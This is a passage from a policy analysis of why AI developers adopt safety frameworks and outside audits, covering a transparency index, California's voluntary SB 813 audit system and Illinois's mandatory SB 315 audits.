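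IBM's result fits better with pressure from customers. The three most transparent companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, averaged 78 out of 100. All three sell mainly to businesses, which can ask hard questions before they sign a contract. Amazon also focuses on businesses but scored about half that average, so the pattern doesn't always hold. CIO Dive reports that many businesses already have outside firms audit their AI systems voluntarily. Platforms face less of this pressure to label AI content because their paying customers are mostly advertisers.

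Insurers could also put pressure on developers by charging them less if they pass an outside audit. None of the three company studies recorded what insurers ask for, so they can't show whether this happens.

Expected laws explain some of the timing, since the leading developers updated their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But companies began publishing frameworks in September 2023, before such laws existed. The three Chinese companies in the 2026 index had no frameworks, and China had no binding national rule specifically on risks from the most advanced models. Mistral had none either, although it is based in the EU, which regulates AI more strictly than most places. So having a law where a company is based is not enough to make it publish a framework, at least before regulators enforce that law.

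Some tools are also easier to use than others. Ready-made tests exist for biological knowledge and hacking, while a controlled trial needs human participants and months of planning. Independent audits lack agreed standards, and Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that audits work best with a defined set of expectations.

Of these factors, private benefit and dependence on rivals best explain which promises companies drop under pressure. Differences in leadership and customers better explain why companies with access to the same tools use them so differently. Both conclusions rest on evidence from a few large companies, so one or two unusual companies could easily change them.

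### A coming test: independent audits

A California law will test whether companies want outside AI risk assessments when they are voluntary. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. It requires the state to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for approving independent organisations that assess AI risks. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these organisations may charge the companies they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. The law does not require any developer to hire one, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the system as voluntary.

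An early draft of the bill offered companies a much bigger reward for certification. If a certified AI system injured someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could prove otherwise, according to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under the final law, a court can consider an audit as evidence, but the audit doesn't settle the case, so companies have less to gain from paying for one.

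The software industry group BSA welcomed the amendment clarifying that audits were optional, but still considered a state system premature. OpenAI called California's approach a step in the right direction and said it would prefer the federal government to require independent assessments. A federal requirement would also apply to OpenAI's American rivals, which fits the idea that companies accept a requirement more readily when their competitors must meet it too.

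Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers of the most advanced models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, and to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Because the auditor checks whether the company has met its obligations under its safety framework, companies could be tempted to write frameworks that are easy to follow, much as many domain owners chose the weakest email policy that Google and Yahoo would accept.

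The largest developers will probably need the Illinois audit anyway, and SB 813 directs California to accept similar audits where practicable. Smaller developers that only California's voluntary system covers will be more informative. If the ones selling to businesses pay for audits and the ones selling to consumers don't, customer demand is the likely reason. If hardly any smaller developers pay for them, outside audits will probably remain rare wherever the law doesn't require them.
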